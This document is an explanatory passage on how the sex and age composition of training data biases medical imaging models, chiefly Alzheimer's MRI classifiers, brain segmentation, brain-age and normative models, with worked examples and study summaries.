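In their most informative test, Weng and colleagues trained models on one collection and tested them on another. For pneumothorax, a large gap between the sexes appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the models had trained on, so the cause must lie at least partly in the NIH test data. Wrong labels are one possible cause. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such software can record "no change from previous" as "no finding". Scores rose when Weng and colleagues chose images with a positive label instead of random ones, especially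 in the NIH collection, which suggests that many of its "healthy" images show disease.

The two studies are compatible. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly measured how performance for each sex changed with the training set, while Weng and colleagues focused on the difference in performance between women and men. Weng and colleagues also found that the share of women and men in training strongly affected performance on some diseases but could not account for all the differences between the sexes.

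### Detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Petersen and colleagues ran the experiment on brain MRI, using the ADNI sample described earlier. They drew five test sets, each with 25 women with Alzheimer's disease, 25 healthy women, 25 men with Alzheimer's disease and 25 healthy men. For each test set they built training and validation sets totalling 379 people, 34.1% of them with the disease, with the share of women rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The number of women with Alzheimer's disease limited the size of every training set, including the all-male ones. The sample had 154 such women, and setting aside 25 for a test set left 129, which is 34.1% of 379.

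They compared two models. One was a 3D CNN that received the whole scan. The other was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a few measurements into a probability:

P(Alzheimer's disease) = S(θ₁ × age + θ₂ × head volume + θ₃ × hippocampus volume + θ₄ × entorhinal cortex volume)

S is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the four weights θ are fitted to the training data. The entorhinal cortex is a region next to the hippocampus that the disease also damages early.

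The mix of women and men in training had no significant effect on the regression for either sex. The CNN tended to improve for both sexes as the share of women rose, but not significantly on the task it was trained for, distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. When the same model was tested on the harder task of separating progressive from stable mild cognitive impairment, a larger share of women in training significantly raised accuracy for both sexes and AUC for men.

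The regression also outperformed the CNN on average. Petersen and colleagues expected it to be more stable because an expert had fixed its features in advance, while a CNN adapts its features to the people in the training set. The share of women and men in the training set affected accuracy more than AUC, probably because accuracy depends on the decision threshold. The team chose each threshold on validation data with the same mix as the training data, so when a model was trained only on men, the threshold applied to women was also chosen using only men.

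This experiment did not change sex alone. The women with Alzheimer's disease or progressive impairment were also younger than the men, and Petersen and colleagues did not match the sexes by age. A larger share of women therefore probably also meant younger patients, so age may explain part of the CNN's improvement. (Their separate experiment on age gave a different pattern.)

In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) removed the age difference between women and men. They started with 573 ADNI participants and randomly dropped people until each combination of five-year age band and diagnosis had as many women as men. This left 432 people, 153 healthy and 63 with Alzheimer's disease in each sex. They drew ten such samples, trained a CNN five times on each, and averaged the results of the 50 models.

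| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

The models missed about 16 of every 100 women with the disease and 29 of every 100 men. At every false-alarm rate, they detected a smaller share of the men, so a different threshold for men could not close the gap without giving men more false alarms than women. Klingenberg and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men but used up to three scans from each person. Women supplied only 47% of the scans in the sample they describe, so a surplus of women's scans does not explain the gap.

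This gap was measured at only one mix of women and men, so it doesn't show how results change as the mix changes. Klingenberg and colleagues considered training on other mixes, but when they halved the size of a balanced training set, accuracy fell so much that they judged single-sex training impractical. Each test set held only nine ill people of each sex, which limits the precision of any single result.

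Other evidence suggests that the gap comes more from the participants than from the type of network. Petersen and colleagues' regression, which used only four numbers, also did significantly better on women across all the training mixes taken together. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, found that a simple neural network also detected Alzheimer's disease better in women. The three studies are not independent, because all of them used ADNI participants.

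Wang and colleagues, who trained models on measurements from MRI scans, found that the gap between the sexes depended on the method. After they handled missing and skewed values more carefully and tuned the settings, the network's average AUC was still 0.924, but the gap was no longer significant. For autism, where women were only 13% of the participants, a combination of several models also showed no significant gap. This is weak evidence that the imbalance was harmless, because the combined model's AUC was only 0.631, and a model that barely beats guessing for men has little room to do worse for women.

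The direction of the gap may also depend on the type of scan. *A confounder controlled machine learning approach* used functional MRI, and its classifiers separated patients from healthy people more accurately among men for both Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. The difference was significant only for schizophrenia.

### Outlining brain structures

Many brain models perform segmentation, marking the boundaries of each structure in a scan. Researchers use the results to measure volumes, so an error that differs between the sexes could distort a study of sex differences. Ioannou, Chockler and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation*, applied the standard experiment to this task. They trained a CNN on 140 white ADNI participants at each of five mixes of women and men, and tested it on 185 white women and 185 white men. Scanner maker, magnet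 strength, age and diagnosis were similar across the sets. They measured performance with the Dice score, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most comparisons of the score for the whole brain showed no significant difference, but the scores for single regions did:

| Test participants | Regions where training only on the other sex gave a significantly lower score | Largest drop in the Dice score |
|---|---|---|
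| Women | 53 of 78 | 0.040, in the posterior cingulate gyrus |
| Men | 36 of 78 | 0.041, in the occipital pole |

Ioannou and colleagues did not correct for testing 78 regions. At their significance level of 0.01, chance would produce about one false positive in 78 independent tests, so it cannot explain significant differences in 53 and 36 regions. No region had a significant difference in the opposite direction. With a balanced training set, the network did significantly worse on women in three regions and on men in none.

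A larger concern is that software drew the "correct" outlines used as labels, because few public scans have outlines drawn by hand. If the software makes slightly different mistakes on women's and men's brains, a network trained on women will learn the mistakes typical of women's scans and score higher on women by repeating them.

*Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) used hand-drawn outlines by a neuroanatomist to study segmentation of the nucleus accumbens, a small brain structure, in healthy adults aged 22 to 35. Three deep networks and an older method that copies outlines from labelled example brains were each trained on one group at a time: Black women, Black men, white women or white men. For the networks, each group had 30 to 33 people. Training on the same sex as the test participants changed the Dice score by 0.005 or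 less, and the change was not significant for any method. Training on the same race raised the score by about 0.02 for the older method and 0.01 for one of the networks. Two networks also gained about 0.01 when both sex and race matched.

This result shows that the effect of sex on segmentation is not universal, even when the labels are hand-drawn and each training set contains only one sex. It does not overturn the findings of Ioannou and colleagues, since the nucleus accumbens may be one of the regions where the sexes differ little.

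### A rare group is different from a group that predicts the diagnosis

The experiments so far either varied the share of women in training or tested a model at one mix of women and men. A different problem arises when sex is linked to the diagnosis in the training set, because a model can then use sex as a shortcut to predict the diagnosis, even when half of the participants are women.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the difference exact. Odds are the chance that a person is ill divided by the chance that the person is healthy. Learning that a person is a woman multiplies the odds by

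factor for women = share of women among the ill / share of women among the healthy

The factor for men uses the shares of men. A factor of 1 means that sex carries no information about the diagnosis.

| Training data | Women among the ill | Women among the healthy | Factor for women | Factor for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women rare (invented) | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Women linked to the disease (invented) | 75% | 25% | 3 | 0.33 |
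| ADNI sample of Petersen and colleagues | 46% | 56% | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| Autism patients with separate healthy controls | 14% | 51% | 0.27 | 1.75 |

In the first row, the model may do badly on women because it has trained on few of them, but guessing from sex does not help it. In the second, it has trained on plenty of women, and guessing from sex helps it a lot. Suppose a brain scan alone gives even odds of disease. A model that fully used the link between sex and diagnosis would score a woman with this scan 0.75 and a man with the same scan 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, it would raise false alarms in healthy women and miss the disease in men.

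The last row uses figures from *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), which pools scans from many sites. Women are 13.6% of its 1,074 autistic participants and 50.7% of the 21,351 healthy people in its training group. The study trained its models only on the healthy group, so they could not learn a link between sex and autism. But training a classifier on both groups would give it a strong shortcut. A rule that called every man autistic and every woman healthy would have a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 51% and a balanced accuracy of 69%. Some of the link is real, since doctors diagnose autism more often in boys, but a clinic's healthy patients would not necessarily be half female, as the control group was.

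Achara and colleagues deliberately linked sex to diagnosis in their training data. They trained a CNN and a transformer (a network that relates distant parts of an image to one another) to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in ADNI scans. In the baseline, the proportions of women and men within each diagnosis were similar in training and testing. In the biased versions, one sex supplied most of the ill people in training and the other most of the healthy people, and the test set reversed this. The share of ill people stayed the same, and no participant was in more than one set.

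Performance dropped markedly on the biased versions, and more for people with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. The networks generally improved on the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and got worse on the rare ones. This pattern would be expected from a shortcut, since a general loss of quality would have lowered the scores for all the combinations.

The reversed test makes the loss in performance look larger than it would be in most clinics. For the invented model that flags every woman, sensitivity and specificity fall from 75% to 50% in a clinic where sex and disease are unrelated, but to 25% on a reversed test. The experiment shows that networks will use sex when it predicts the diagnosis, but not how much performance would drop with the milder imbalance in an ordinary ADNI sample.

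### How a network reads sex from a brain scan

The shortcut is possible only if a network can predict a person's sex from the scan, and it usually can. *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (2025) reports an AUC of 1.00 for predicting sex in UK Biobank and of 0.90 to 0.93, depending on age, in a second cohort. Achara and colleagues trained networks for the same task on ADNI, OASIS-3 and the Human Connectome Project, a study of healthy young adults. The F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, ranged from 0.87 to 0.94.

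Head size is the simplest clue to sex in a brain scan, because men have larger heads on average. *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias* controlled for head volume by removing its effect from each brain measurement, and by training on women and men with matching head volumes. The models still classified sex with high accuracy, so the shape or proportions of brain regions must also carry information about sex.

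A scan's brightness and contrast could also help a network predict sex, for example if one hospital scanned mostly women. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of contrast and anatomy separately. They used a pretrained system to turn each scan into an image that keeps the anatomy but suppresses differences in contrast, and a code of 512 numbers that mainly describes the contrast. They then trained separate networks on the original scans, the anatomy images and the contrast codes. The table gives each network's balanced accuracy in predicting sex.

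| Training data | Test data | Original scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | OASIS-3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | ADNI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Connectome Project | Connectome Project | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| OASIS-3 | ADNI | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| ADNI | OASIS-3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| OASIS-3 | Connectome Project | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ADNI | Connectome Project | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
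| Connectome Project | OASIS-3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Connectome Project | ADNI | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Within a collection, anatomy alone was about as informative about a person's sex as the full scan. The contrast code also carried some information, but this mostly disappeared in a new collection, except when a network trained on ADNI was tested on OASIS-3. Evening out the brightness of scans will therefore not stop a network from identifying a person's sex.

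The separation was imperfect, because the contrast codes still predicted the volume inside the skull fairly well. Some of their information about sex may therefore be about head size. Avci and colleagues argue that the codes could predict this volume mostly because of differences between sites, since the scan settings alone predicted it nearly as well.

A diagnostic model may not use sex even when sex can be read from the scans. A network trained to classify sex learns features that separate women from men, but one trained on diagnosis learns them only if they lower its error. Sex alone cannot lower that error when the factor in the earlier table is 1. In ADNI, for example, Avci and colleagues could read sex from the scans with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, yet Petersen and colleagues found no significant slope when they changed the share of women in training and classified Alzheimer's disease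 against health.

Achara and colleagues looked for signs that the biased models used information about sex. They ranked brain regions by their importance to the baseline model, the biased model and a model that classified sex. They then checked whether the regions that were more important to the biased model than to the baseline were also more important to the sex classifier. For the two sex-biased data sets, the rank correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 with the CNN, and 0.66 and 0.67 with the transformer, where 1 is perfect agreement.

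This comparison is flawed because both differences subtract the same baseline, which can make them correlate even if the two models have nothing in common. Achara and colleagues therefore ran a permutation test to estimate how strong a correlation this overlap would produce by chance. The correlations exceeded that level only in the first of the two data sets, where they did so for both networks, so the drop on the reversed test is better evidence that the models used sex than the maps of important regions are.

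### Why the results differ

A network should need training examples of both sexes only if it represents women and men with the same diagnosis differently. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits, but not on brain scans. The study retrained the last layer of a pretrained model on 11 sets of equal size, with a subgroup's share rising from 0% to 100%. Accuracy did not change for some subgroups, while for others it rose by up to 14 points over the full range. Neither a subgroup's rarity in pretraining nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted how much it would gain.

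A better predictor was the distance between the two subgroups in the model's internal features, measured among examples with the same label. Their measure runs from 0, when the two subgroups have identical features, to 1, when their features do not overlap at all. If the distance is at most ε for each label, and two models differ only in the last layer, then

change in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

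With ε = 0.02 and an overall change of one point, the accuracy for women could change by at most five points. A network that sorted digits into odd and even needed training examples both above and below five, because these have different shapes, but it classified red digits equally well whether it had trained on red or green ones. In two large chest X-ray models, images of women and men were closer together than images taken from different angles, and balancing the sexes made little difference.

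The same idea may explain why the mix of women and men affected some segmentation results more clearly than diagnosis. A network that outlines a brain fold has to follow the local anatomy, which differs between women and men in some regions. A network that detects Alzheimer's disease can instead rely on shrinkage that looks similar in both sexes, provided that it allows for head size.

A model that does not adjust for head size can wrongly classify healthy people as patients. In an invented example, the hippocampus is 0.45% of head volume in healthy people and 15% smaller in patients. Men's heads average 1,550 ml and women's 1,350 ml.

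| | Healthy hippocampus | Hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7.0 ml | 5.9 ml |
| Women | 6.1 ml | 5.2 ml |

A model trained only on men might set its cut-off halfway between the averages for healthy and ill men, at about 6.45 ml, and flag the average healthy woman as ill. A cut-off of 0.42% of head volume would work for both sexes. Petersen and colleagues' regression included head volume, which probably helped make it insensitive to the mix of women and men in training.

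Training set size also matters. Larrazabal and colleagues had tens of thousands of chest X-rays in each training set, while Petersen and colleagues had 379 people for training and validation together. With so few people, random differences between runs can hide a small effect, so Petersen and colleagues' finding of no effect for Alzheimer's disease is less certain than the effect found in chest X-rays.

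The stage at which doctors diagnose the disease could explain why models often score higher on women, but researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may decline more than men with the same amount of brain damage, and so receive a diagnosis earlier in the disease. Women's scans would then show milder damage, which could make them better training examples for recognising early disease but would also make them harder to classify. Women's scans were in fact easier to classify.

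*Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* (Massoumzadeh, Tiemann Powles and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 imaging studies, describes evidence that points the other way. Women start with an advantage in verbal memory and keep it even when amyloid has built up in their brains, until they develop mild cognitive impairment. Doctors who rely on memory tests could therefore diagnose women later, when the damage is easier to see. In one group with early-onset disease, women and men scored similarly on a common cognitive test, although the women had more amyloid and tau, another protein that builds up in the disease. The review calls the evidence on cognitive scores conflicting.

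Klingenberg and colleagues compared ill women and men on three clinical scales and found no consistent difference in severity. On one scale the men scored slightly worse in six of the ten samples, which should have made them easier to detect. But if women can have more brain damage at the same score, equal scores do not rule out a difference in stage. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest comparing amyloid and tau levels instead.

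They also suggest that the disease may vary more among men, or that healthy men may have more hidden signs of it. The importance of each brain region to their CNN varied 10% to 30% more among male patients than among female patients. Men are also at higher risk of disease in the brain's blood vessels, so an Alzheimer's diagnosis may more often cover mixed causes in men. ADNI's entry rules exclude many such patients, so this is a smaller problem there than in an ordinary memory clinic.

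## What a skewed age range in training does

An age imbalance usually does more harm than a sex imbalance, because healthy ageing shrinks the brain in many of the same places as dementia. Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, compared 80 ADNI participants who had Alzheimer's disease with 79 healthy controls. Among the controls, older people had less grey matter in the hippocampus and temporal lobes, which the disease also damages. The 25 oldest patients, who averaged 82 years, showed widespread tissue loss compared with the controls, who averaged 76. The 25 youngest patients, who averaged 69, showed no significant loss. When the researchers corrected for age, they found clear loss in the youngest patients and no significant loss in the oldest.

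Patients also tend to be older than controls. In the OASIS-3 sample used in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues, 2026), people with Alzheimer's disease were 73.8 years old on average and healthy people were 68.2.

Age is also continuous, so a training set with enough women and men can still miss part of the age range. A model trained on people aged 55 to 75 has to extrapolate when it scores an 85-year-old. The pattern it learned may not hold at that age, because the brain does not shrink at the same rate throughout life.

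### Classifiers whose patients are older than their controls

In an invented example, the healthy hippocampus shrinks by 0.05 ml a year, and Alzheimer's disease removes another 1 ml at any age.

| Age | Average healthy hippocampus | Average hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.0 ml | 6.0 ml |
| 72 | 6.4 ml | 5.4 ml |
| 84 | 5.8 ml | 4.8 ml |

If everyone in the training set is about 72, a model might put its cut-off halfway between the patients' average and the controls' average, at 5.9 ml. It would classify the average healthy 84-year-old as diseased and the average 60-year-old with the disease as healthy. Matching patients and controls by age does not prevent these errors, because the two groups in this training set are already the same age.

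The same thing happened in real data. Dukart and colleagues' patients and controls both had an average age of 76, and a support vector machine classified 83% of them correctly. The patients misclassified as controls were significantly younger than the controls misclassified as patients. *Julearn*, which presents software for testing models without data leakage, repeated the comparison and found the same age difference.

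Falahati, Ferreira and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer’s Disease*, also found that their model tended to mistake older controls for patients and younger patients for controls. They studied 297 patients and 340 controls from ADNI and a similar European study, and the two groups' average ages were less than a year apart. The 31 controls misclassified as patients averaged 79.1 years, compared with 74.5 for the other controls. The 54 patients the model missed averaged 73.3 years, compared with 76.2 for those it detected.

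If the patients are older than the controls, a model can also use age as a shortcut. The table shows an invented training set of 400 people. As with sex, the factor for each age band is its share of the patients divided by its share of the controls.

| | Under 65 | 65 to 80 | Over 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 10 | 100 | 90 | 200 |
| Healthy | 70 | 100 | 30 | 200 |
| Factor | 0.14 | 1 | 3 | |

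Suppose a healthy 83-year-old has a little brain shrinkage, and the signs of disease alone would put the chance of illness at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. A model that fully used the link between age and diagnosis in its training data would multiply those odds by 3 and score the person 0.60, a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose also that an ill 60-year-old has a scan that alone would put the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The model would multiply those odds by one seventh, score the person 0.36 and miss the disease. The model should make some adjustment for the real rise in risk with age, but the size of that adjustment should be based on the clinic's patients.

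Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, measured this kind of harm in a CNN that detected HIV infection from brain MRI. Their 122 patients averaged 51 years old and their 223 controls averaged 45. Balanced accuracy was 71.6% on all participants and only slightly lower, at 68.4%, on a subset in which patients and controls had similar ages. But within that subset, the network detected 66% of the older patients and only 36% of those younger than about 50.

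The network's internal features predicted the controls' ages with a correlation of 0.95, and it relied on areas near the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that widen as people get older. A version that Zhao and colleagues trained to suppress information about age identified 63% of the younger patients, which is good evidence that age had caused many of the original network's misses.

### Changing the age mix in ADNI

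Petersen and colleagues repeated their experiment with age in place of sex. They split their ADNI sample at the median age of 73 and varied the share of younger people in training from 0% to 100%. They again compared a CNN with a logistic regression, which now also received the participant's sex.

Only two effects were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. As the share of younger people in training rose from none to all, the regression became about 7 points more accurate at separating younger people with Alzheimer's disease from younger healthy people, and the CNN became about 8 points more accurate at separating progressive from stable mild cognitive impairment in younger people. Accuracy on older people tended to fall, but not significantly. This resembles the pattern expected when a model needs examples of the group it is tested on, whereas adding women to the training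 set had tended to help both sexes.

The regression's accuracy on younger people depended on the age mix of its training set, even though age was one of its inputs. A weight for age that suits people over 73 may not suit people of 60. Neither significant effect was on the AUC, so the decision threshold may also have contributed, as in the experiment on sex. With only two broad age groups, the experiment cannot show what happens at the extremes, such as among people over 85.

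### Models that estimate a person's age

A brain-age model learns to estimate age from the scans of healthy people. Researchers subtract a person's real age from the estimate and treat the result, the brain-age gap, as a sign of how fast the brain is ageing. Dukart and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such a model estimated that people with mild Alzheimer's disease were about ten years older than they really were.

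These models pull their estimates towards the average age in training. To see why, suppose that a scan gives a noisy reading of age, equal to the real age plus an error e. Let μ be the average age in training, σ_A the spread of ages and σ_e the spread of the errors. The regression with the smallest average squared error is

estimated age = μ + b × (reading − μ), with b = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_e²)

Because b is always below 1, the model moves every estimate part of the way toward μ. With an average training age of 60, a spread of 12 years and errors of 6 years, b is 144/180, or 0.8. The average healthy 80-year-old then gets an estimate of 76, and the average healthy 40-year-old gets 44. With a spread of only 6 years, b falls to 0.5 and the 80-year-old gets 70. With the original spread but an average age of 50, the 80-year-old gets 74. A narrower age range or a younger training sample therefore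 makes old brains look even younger than they are.

This pull toward age 60 can hide disease. An 80-year-old patient whose brain looks 85 gets an estimate of 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80, so the gap between estimated and actual age is zero. The pull is common in practice. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* tested four public models on four outside data sets and found age-dependent errors in all of them, especially a tendency to underestimate older people's ages.

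*Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* reports age estimates for people aged 7 to 20. The estimates followed the line 0.77 × real age + 3.16 years, which puts a 20-year-old at 18.6. The line gives the correct age at about 13.7, near the middle of the range. In the simple regression, the slope equals R², the share of the variation in age that the model explains. The study's R² was 0.76, close to the slope of 0.77.

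The usual correction, set out in *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence*, has two steps. Researchers fit a line to the gaps in the training set and then subtract the value on that line from each new person's gap:

gap = α × real age + β

corrected gap = gap − (α × real age + β)

In the example with an average age of 60, the line is 12 − 0.2 × age. At age 80 it gives −4, so the patient's corrected gap is 0 − (−4) = 4 years, which is most of the true difference of 5.

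The correction uses the person's real age to adjust the estimate, which can make a poor model look good. A model that estimates 60 for everyone has learned nothing from the scans. But its gap is always 60 minus the real age, so the fitted line matches it exactly and every corrected gap is zero. Adding those gaps to the real ages gives "corrected" estimates with no error. For this reason, the study of association tracts reported accuracy only for uncorrected estimates.

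Another common correction, used in *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms*, fits a line to the estimates instead of the gaps, subtracts the intercept and divides by the slope. In the example, the patient's estimate becomes (80 − 12) / 0.8 = 85, which restores the full gap of 5 years. This method corrects the estimate without using the new person's real age, but it enlarges random errors, here by a quarter.

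Readers can sometimes tell which kind of correction a study used from the correlation between estimated and real age, because subtracting an intercept and dividing by a slope cannot change it. In the study of people aged 7 to 20, the correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.92 after correction and the average error fell from 1.55 to 1.41 years. Those gains almost certainly came from using real ages in the correction, not from getting more information out of the scans. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* compared three corrections and chose the one based on subtraction because it gave the lowest error. That test favours a method that uses the real age, regardless of how useful the method is for detecting disease.

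Both corrections also assume that one straight line fits all ages. If few people in the training set are over 80, younger people largely determine the line used to correct the oldest. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same age is safer, because the pull then affects both groups alike.

### Which ages to train a brain-age model on

Several studies changed the age distribution of the training set instead of relying only on a later correction. *Multimodal predictors of disability progression and processing speed decline* started with 58,317 healthy people and generated extra examples at sparse ages, bringing the total to 150,517. It also applied a later correction, because corrections alone leave some of the bias. The extra examples give rare ages more weight in training, but they add little new information about old brains.

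*Brain-age prediction* (2024) compared ways of dividing the age range and found that separate models for ages 5 to 40 and 40 to 90 gave the best balance between accuracy and the share of age variation explained. Accuracy levelled off once the training set had more than about 1,600 people. *Brain Age in Conduct Disorder*, which used the resulting model, reports that the model's final training set had 35,683 people.

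*A Two-Stage Multi-Modal MRI Framework for Lifespan Brain Age Prediction* (2026) covers ages from before birth to old age. On scans from outside sources, models that handled the whole range at once had average errors of more than 26 years for adults and 36 years for elderly people. The study's system first chooses a life stage, then applies a model trained on that stage, which cut the error for elderly people to 5.4 years. Part of this improvement probably comes from the narrower age range alone, since a model trained only on elderly people is unlikely to estimate an age of 40. But the narrower range also biases estimates more strongly towards the average age within each stage.

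Researchers can also match the training ages to those of the patients they want to study. *Brain aging patterns among nine neurological disorders* did this for each disorder, which left 641 healthy people to train the model for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 34,308 to train the one for Alzheimer's disease. The brain-age gaps for different disorders therefore come from models of very different precision.

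Matching the training ages may matter less for other tasks. *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition* predicted cognitive scores from 1,439 brain measurements. Its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.095 for models trained on the same age group as the people tested, 0.090 for models trained on all ages and 0.085 for models trained on a different age group. The order was consistent, but all the models predicted cognition poorly.

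### Reference models fitted to people who are too young

A reference model, also called a normative model, describes the normal range of a brain measurement at each age and for each sex. It compares a new person with that range and returns a deviation score:

z = (measured value − expected value) / expected spread

Researchers commonly count a region as an outlier if its z-score is below −1.96, which should happen in about 2.5% of healthy people. Suppose the healthy hippocampus averages 6.0 ml at age 80, with a standard deviation of 0.6 ml. A person with 5.6 ml has a z-score of −0.7, which is normal. If the model was trained mostly on people in their fifties, whose brains shrink more slowly, it might predict 6.8 ml at 80. The same person would then have a z-score of −2.0 and count as an outlier.

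Elleaume and colleagues tested the effect of a skewed age range in OASIS-3, using 865 healthy people and 167 with Alzheimer's disease. They fitted models for 167 brain regions to samples of between 5 and 600 healthy people, with ten random draws at each size. Some samples had the same age distribution as the full training set, while others had too many younger or too many older people. In separate runs, they kept the ages representative and varied the ratio of women to men from 1:10 to 10:1. They used the model fitted to all 692 healthy people in the training set as the benchmark.

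The table compares each skewed sample with a representative one. Values are in standard deviations of each measure, so rows can be compared within a column.

| Skew in the sample | Increase in prediction error | Increase in error of the z scores |
|---|---|---|
| Too many younger people | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Too many older people | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Ten men for every woman | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ten women for every man | 0.08 | 0.09 |

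Training sets with too many younger people did by far the most damage. They exaggerated the shrinkage of older people's brains, while sets with too many older people hid shrinkage in younger people's brains. Even models trained on representative samples gave less reliable scores at the youngest and oldest ages.

With a representative sample of 200 people, the quality of fit reached about 92% to 95% of its final value. Elleaume and colleagues then fitted models to 42,747 scans of healthy volunteers from UK Biobank and adjusted them to OASIS-3. The adjustment needed only 50 OASIS-3 participants to reach a similar fit. However, the adjusted models found fewer outliers among the patients. In the left hippocampus, 17% of patients were outliers, compared with 31% when the model was fitted directly to OASIS-3. The ages of the people used for the adjustment still mattered, although UK Biobank covered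 the whole range. The adjustment shifts only the average level of each measurement, so a shift that suits younger participants may be wrong for older ones.

### The reviewers' objection

*eLife*, the journal that published the study, prints its reviews. One reviewer argued that the harm from young samples probably reflected a mismatch between young training participants and older test participants. Elleaume and colleagues agreed and added a measure of how well a training sample covers the test ages. They divided the age range into 20 bands and calculated

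coverage = Σ min(training people in band, test people in band) / Σ test people in band

This formula uses the number of people in each age band, not their share of the sample, so a larger sample can make up for skew. If a test set has 10 people in their sixties and 10 in their seventies, a training sample with 45 and 5 covers 15 of the 20, or 75%. A sample twice as large with the same skew, 90 and 10, covers all of them. But full coverage is a weak standard, because it requires only as many training people as test people in each band.

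In OASIS-3, samples with too many younger people had low coverage at every size. Elleaume and colleagues repeated the study in AIBL with 403 healthy people and 60 patients, and there the young samples caught up with the others as sample size increased. A second reviewer noticed this and asked whether brains vary more at some ages. Elleaume and colleagues found similar variation across age in both collections. They attributed the difference to coverage, which rose steadily in AIBL because its participants span a narrower and older age range.

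Training on a young sample sometimes seemed to separate patients from healthy people better, because it raised the number of outlier regions in both groups, but more in patients. With the full training set, patients averaged 14 outlier regions and healthy people 4. But a classifier that used the z scores was no better at telling the groups apart, and its AUC reached the full model's 0.86 with only about 15 people in the reference sample. Checking the AUC would therefore not have revealed the fault, even though a doctor reading one patient's z scores could be badly misled.

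OASIS-3 has many older people, so the benchmark and the test set both favoured older samples. The study therefore cannot show that having too many older people in training is harmless in general, and it did more damage in AIBL than in OASIS-3. The study also included nobody over 83, because the researchers kept to the ages that UK Biobank covers.

### Who the people of each age are

A training set with the right number of people at each age can still be biased if those people are unusual for their age. In *Sample composition alters associations between age and brain structure*, LeWinn, Sheridan and colleagues (2017) studied 1,162 American children and adolescents aged 3 to 18. The participants came from better-off families than average, and 35% had a parent with education beyond a college degree, compared with 11% in the census data.

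The researchers used raking, a survey method that adjusts each participant's statistical weight until the weighted sample matches the population on several traits at once. They matched the sample on race and ethnicity, sex, parents' education and family income, but not age. They then fitted curves to the weighted and unweighted data and compared the ages at which each brain measurement peaked.

| Measurement | Peak age, unweighted | Peak age, weighted |
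|---|---|---|
| Cortical volume | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Cortical surface area | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Amygdala volume | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Hippocampus volume | 10.0 | 8.3 |

Weighting the same scans therefore changed the estimated pattern of normal growth, although the estimates for cortical thickness, which declined steadily with age, barely changed. LeWinn and colleagues warn against interpreting the ends of the curves, where they had few children, and the peaks also depend on the type of curve fitted. Weighting cannot represent a group that is missing from the sample, gives unreliable results for a group with few members, and corrects only for traits that the researchers measured.

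### Comparing the choices

Matching ages means giving patients and controls the same age distribution, which removes the shortcut. In the invented set of 400, a team could keep 10 people from each diagnosis under 65, 100 from each between 65 and 80, and 30 from each over 80. That leaves 280 people and a factor of 1 in every band. The team should match the whole distribution, not just the average. In the HIV study, the controls' ages were spread twice as widely as the patients', so equal averages would still have left age informative. Matching also removes the real rise in risk with age from the training data, so the clinic may need to account for it when interpreting a score.

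Sampling ages evenly, with the same number of people in each band, doesn't stop age from predicting the diagnosis. Suppose the team cuts every band in the invented set to 80 people and keeps the mix of diagnoses within each. The over-80s would then be 60 ill and 20 healthy, and the under-65s 10 ill and 70 healthy. Sampling evenly suits brain-age and reference models, which train only on healthy people and need enough examples at the extremes. It doesn't remove a brain-age model's pull towards the average, although a wider spread of ages weakens that pull. An even sample is also hard to collect, because few people over 85 are healthy and willing to be scanned, and those who are may be unusual.

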